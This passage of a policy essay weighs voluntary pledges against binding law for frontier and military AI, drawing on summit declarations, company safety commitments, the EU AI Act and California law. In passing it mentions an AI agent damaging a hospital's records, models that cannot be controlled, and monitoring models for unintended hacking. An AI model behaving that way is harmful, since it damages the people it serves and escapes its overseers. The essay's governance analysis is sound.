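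Starting with a general agreement and adding binding limits later has worked before. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required states to cooperate and share research but set no limits on the chemicals that damaged it. Two years later, states added limits in the Montreal Protocol. The United States, a leading producer, supported controls, and the industry expected substitutes to become available. The 1992 UN climate convention began similarly, with nearly universal membership and few firm obligations, but decades later its members were still arguing about who should cut emissions and by how much.

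Frontier AI looks more like climate, because governments expect large economic gains from it and have no substitute for it. A treaty drafted now would probably cover the subjects on which views converged at the July Dialogue, such as access, skills, rights and child protection. Those rules could help many people, but a company could obey all of them and still train a model that nobody could control. If negotiators insisted on a limit instead, the United States would probably not join the treaty, and China might not either.

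On present evidence, the two-state route has the better chance of producing a meaningful limit, though the chance is small. It needs much less agreement to begin, and the two governments are at least talking. Other states still have good reason to prepare. The September signatories could draft the statute of their proposed institution and decide on its voting rule, so that its design would be ready if the US and China produced a text. They could also announce when they would open their own negotiations if no such text appeared, which supporters of a treaty in Geneva did not do.

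## Should frontier AI rules start as voluntary commitments or as binding law?

Governments should probably start with a mix of binding law and voluntary commitments. They could make it a legal duty to report on frontier models and admit outside examiners, and leave limits on the models voluntary until a date set in advance. Voluntary commitments have given lawmakers useful wording, but governments and companies have tended to drop the burdensome parts when they feared falling behind a rival.

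### Stepping stone or substitute

Supporters of soft law see it as a step toward binding law. Governments or companies agree on terms and try out practices that place little burden on them, and lawmakers later make the parts that worked compulsory. Critics see soft law as a substitute for binding law because they think a pledge relieves public pressure and lets its signatories tell legislators that the problem is being handled.

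| What to look at | If pledges are a stepping stone | If pledges are a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Content | It becomes more demanding over time | It stays vague or loses its costly parts |
| Signatories | They stay, and others join | They leave when the text becomes specific |
| Conduct | It changes before any law requires it | It changes only where change is cheap |
| Lawmakers | They reuse the wording | They cite the pledge as a reason to wait |

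Both hypotheses are hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge. Governments that dislike binding law are the most likely to propose a voluntary text, so the same reluctance may explain both the pledge and the lack of a law. Some wording from the eleven guiding principles of 2019 has lasted, but the principles had no known effect on any army.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

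The United States launched a declaration on military AI in February 2023 and released a revised version that November. In its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), the U.S. State Department announced that 45 endorsing states were joining it to put ten measures into practice. One measure is that a state's defence personnel should be able to audit how its military AI was built, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute.

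The South China Morning Post reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed the declaration but China did not. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) says Libya also joined, and calls the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus. By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsers. The State Department hosted their first plenary meeting that month, where they planned three working groups, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At that point the declaration was developing much as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts.

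### The military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, and each produced a non-binding document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the figures for the first two. The third row combines the signing-day count in Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) with the later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

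| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 on the ministry's undated list | No | No |

Reuters reports that China endorsed neither of the earlier documents, but RSIS, which goes through the summits one by one, says China endorsed the first and is probably right.

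The loss of support in 2026 fits the substitute hypothesis fairly well. The new text had 20 principles, including robust testing and sharing information about national oversight. A UN researcher who advised on the process told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less. Poland and the three Baltic states, which left the landmine treaty for similar reasons, are missing from the Spanish list.

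Grantland and colleagues connect the American refusal to another likely cause, the Trump administration's wider retreat from multilateral work. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations. The United States was also turning down language close to its own. The 2026 text encouraged clear chains of command and control, and the 2023 declaration had already called for a "responsible human chain of command and control", in the copy kept by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Delegates in A Coruña also told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate.

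The summits led to General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits. The second resolution called for a three-day exchange among states in Geneva. But RSIS found that the summit text left out three of the five core recommendations an expert commission had made in 2025. States kept the general principles but omitted the recommendation for a legally binding agreement to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

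### Did the declarations change any army?

There is no well-documented case of an army changing its conduct because of the Political Declaration or the REAIM documents. Armies keep much of the relevant information secret, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nothing changed. The secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a government acted on its endorsement.

The United States wrote the declaration, and auditors have looked at how the Pentagon follows its own voluntary tenets on responsible AI, which address similar issues. In the October 2026 survey of ten projects, six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, KJZZ reports. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets could hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

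Political leaders also pushed for speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the military's adoption of AI. In September Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. None of this necessarily breaks the declaration, because an army can expand its use of AI and still test it properly. But the declaration gave officials who wanted more testing little to use against a minister who disagreed.

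### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level, according to the law firm Freshfields. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt but said formal regulation would have to back it up.

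The best-known Western developers kept their promise to publish safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and several smaller companies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. More organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The pledge therefore changed companies' publication practices without a law.

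The promise to halt is harder to check, because each company chooses its own threshold, measures its own model and judges its own safeguards. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. That is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for competition in Freshfields' summary.

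A reasonable argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The new policy also provides for published risk reports, from which outsiders could learn more about the company's models. But the same argument shows why pledges made one company at a time are weak. A company has the strongest reason to abandon a promise to stop during a close race, which is when the promise is most useful.

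### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier models. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it at length. Each company commits to four things:

- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities, and for hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
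- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

In the quoted passages, the companies promise to fix what they find, but they do not name a level of risk at which they would stop. The accord is weaker on that point than the Seoul commitments.

The accord has no penalties and names neither the auditors nor an agency to supervise the companies, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *Trump's AI Accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves "independent" undefined. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow brief and still claim to have met its commitment. This gap is real, though Desai would profit from stricter standards because her firm sells AI audits.

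Lawmakers could treat the accord as a first draft of a law. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The administration has instead presented it as an alternative to law. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

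Still, the administration opposed such legislation before the accord, so the accord did not cause the opposition. Some official pressure also continued after the accord. By late October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a White House task force was considering how existing liability law might apply to them.

A pledge can also gain legal force without a new statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records and the hospital sued the developer, the hospital's lawyers could point out that six leading developers had promised outside audits and that this one had none. A regulator could also argue that a company misled its customers by promising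 audits that never took place. Both routes depend on judges and officials willing to use them, and the lawsuit would come after the damage.

### Binding rules in Europe and California

The European Union has the most developed binding rules on frontier models. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. MIRI's draft treaty would go further and ban training at a tenth of that level.

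Enforcement has barely begun. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fines were publicly known by early December. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is therefore too early to claim that the law has changed conduct more than the Seoul pledges did.

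The European rules show how pledges and law can support each other. In 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice that companies can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for a framework much like those promised in Seoul. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the act's duties still apply to both companies. The EU had agreed on the act before the Seoul summit, so voluntary practice influenced the details but not the decision to legislate.

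California copied the voluntary model more directly. Since January 2026 a state law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But each company still decides what its framework promises, and it can make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

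Governments can also withdraw binding rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to introduce testing and risk assessment for AI and required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. If the rules had been in a statute, Congress would have had to vote to repeal them, and leaving a treaty would have required the United States to withdraw formally.

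### What soft rules do well

Alexander Blanchard bases his case against a "ban or bust" choice on research with a SIPRI colleague. They found policymakers weighing many options, including how restrictive the rules should be and whether to cover human rights as well as the law of war. Some favour gradual steps, while others fear that a modest agreement would prevent a stronger one later. Blanchard accepts that a franker discussion might show governments are further apart than they thought, but says they would at least know where they stood.

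He is right that the choice between voluntary commitments and binding law is a false one, and these cases give little support to the strong form of the substitute hypothesis. No government is known to have abandoned a planned law because of one of these pledges. The United States already opposed a weapons treaty when it launched the Political Declaration, and the Trump administration already opposed broad legislation when it signed the accord.

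Soft rules also have practical advantages for frontier AI. Companies can sign them directly and revise a test method as soon as it stops working. Mondaq's analysis warns that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. For military AI, RSIS suggests that any further summit should work on implementation instead of producing a fourth document. That would be a better use of soft law, because the existing texts already contain principles whose implementation nobody has checked.

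The evidence does not support the expectation that pledges will win over governments that oppose binding rules. After three years of military declarations, neither leading power had joined the latest one. Voluntary wording made its way into California law and the European code because legislators there already wanted rules and could pass them by majority vote.

### A framework convention with later protocols

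One way to combine soft and binding rules is a framework convention, in which states first accept general legal duties, such as reporting and cooperation, and add limits in later protocols. The ozone and climate treaties both began this way, with very different results.

The main danger is delay. States adopted the World Health Organization's tobacco convention in 2003 but did not agree on its first protocol, against smuggling, until 2012, and the protocol entered into force only in 2018. Fifteen years would be far too long for frontier AI. A government could also join an AI convention, help to weaken each protocol and then accept none of them.

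The CCW offers a partial remedy, because it opened with three finished protocols and requires every member to accept at least two. An AI convention could open with a finished protocol on incident reporting that every member must accept. Fewer states would probably join early, but each would have accepted at least one specific duty.

### A mixed instrument

On the last night in Geneva, delegates briefly considered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The CCW's Protocol V already does something similar, combining binding duties on unexploded munitions with a technical annex of voluntary good practice.

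Bruun points out that earlier treaties also used detailed restrictions to explain what a general rule meant for a particular weapon. The amended mines protocol, for example, requires armies to mark and fence certain minefields. An AI agreement could similarly make outside testing compulsory and put the test methods in a voluntary annex, which experts could update every few months without renegotiating the treaty.

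Such an agreement would fail if negotiators made all the demanding commitments voluntary. This is a serious risk because Bruun concludes that national and strategic interests have influenced arms control agreements more than anything else. The Paris climate agreement has a comparable weakness, since its members must submit plans to cut emissions but have no legal duty to meet the targets in them. The binding part of an AI agreement would therefore need at least one duty that a reluctant government would not carry out voluntarily, such as letting foreign experts examine test results.

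### Pledges with a date for becoming law

A third design is a voluntary commitment that becomes law on a fixed date. A 1998 European agreement came close to this. The carmakers' association promised to cut average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission said it would propose legislation if they failed. The average in 2008 was still above 150 grams, and the EU adopted binding limits the following year. The pledge gave lawmakers a target and a measure that the industry already accepted, but it postponed the law by about a decade.

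The carmakers faced a legislature that could act without their consent. States negotiating by consensus face no such body, and no one was penalized when Guterres's 2026 deadline for a weapons treaty passed. A stronger deadline would be written into the original agreement, so that a voluntary duty becomes binding on the chosen date unless the members vote to stop it. A government that wanted to keep the duty voluntary would then have to persuade other members, whereas in the Geneva talks it could block a binding rule by refusing consent.

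If voluntary commitments were set to become binding on a fixed date, reluctant governments might decline to sign, accept only a text too weak to matter, or withdraw just before the date. An American president also could not guarantee that the commitments would become a treaty, because the Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote.

The United States and China could try the method first on warnings about AI incidents. They could exchange these warnings voluntarily for 18 months. After that, each would be legally required to send them unless it had publicly announced its withdrawal. If one country withdrew, the other would know not to rely on it to keep to a limit on training.
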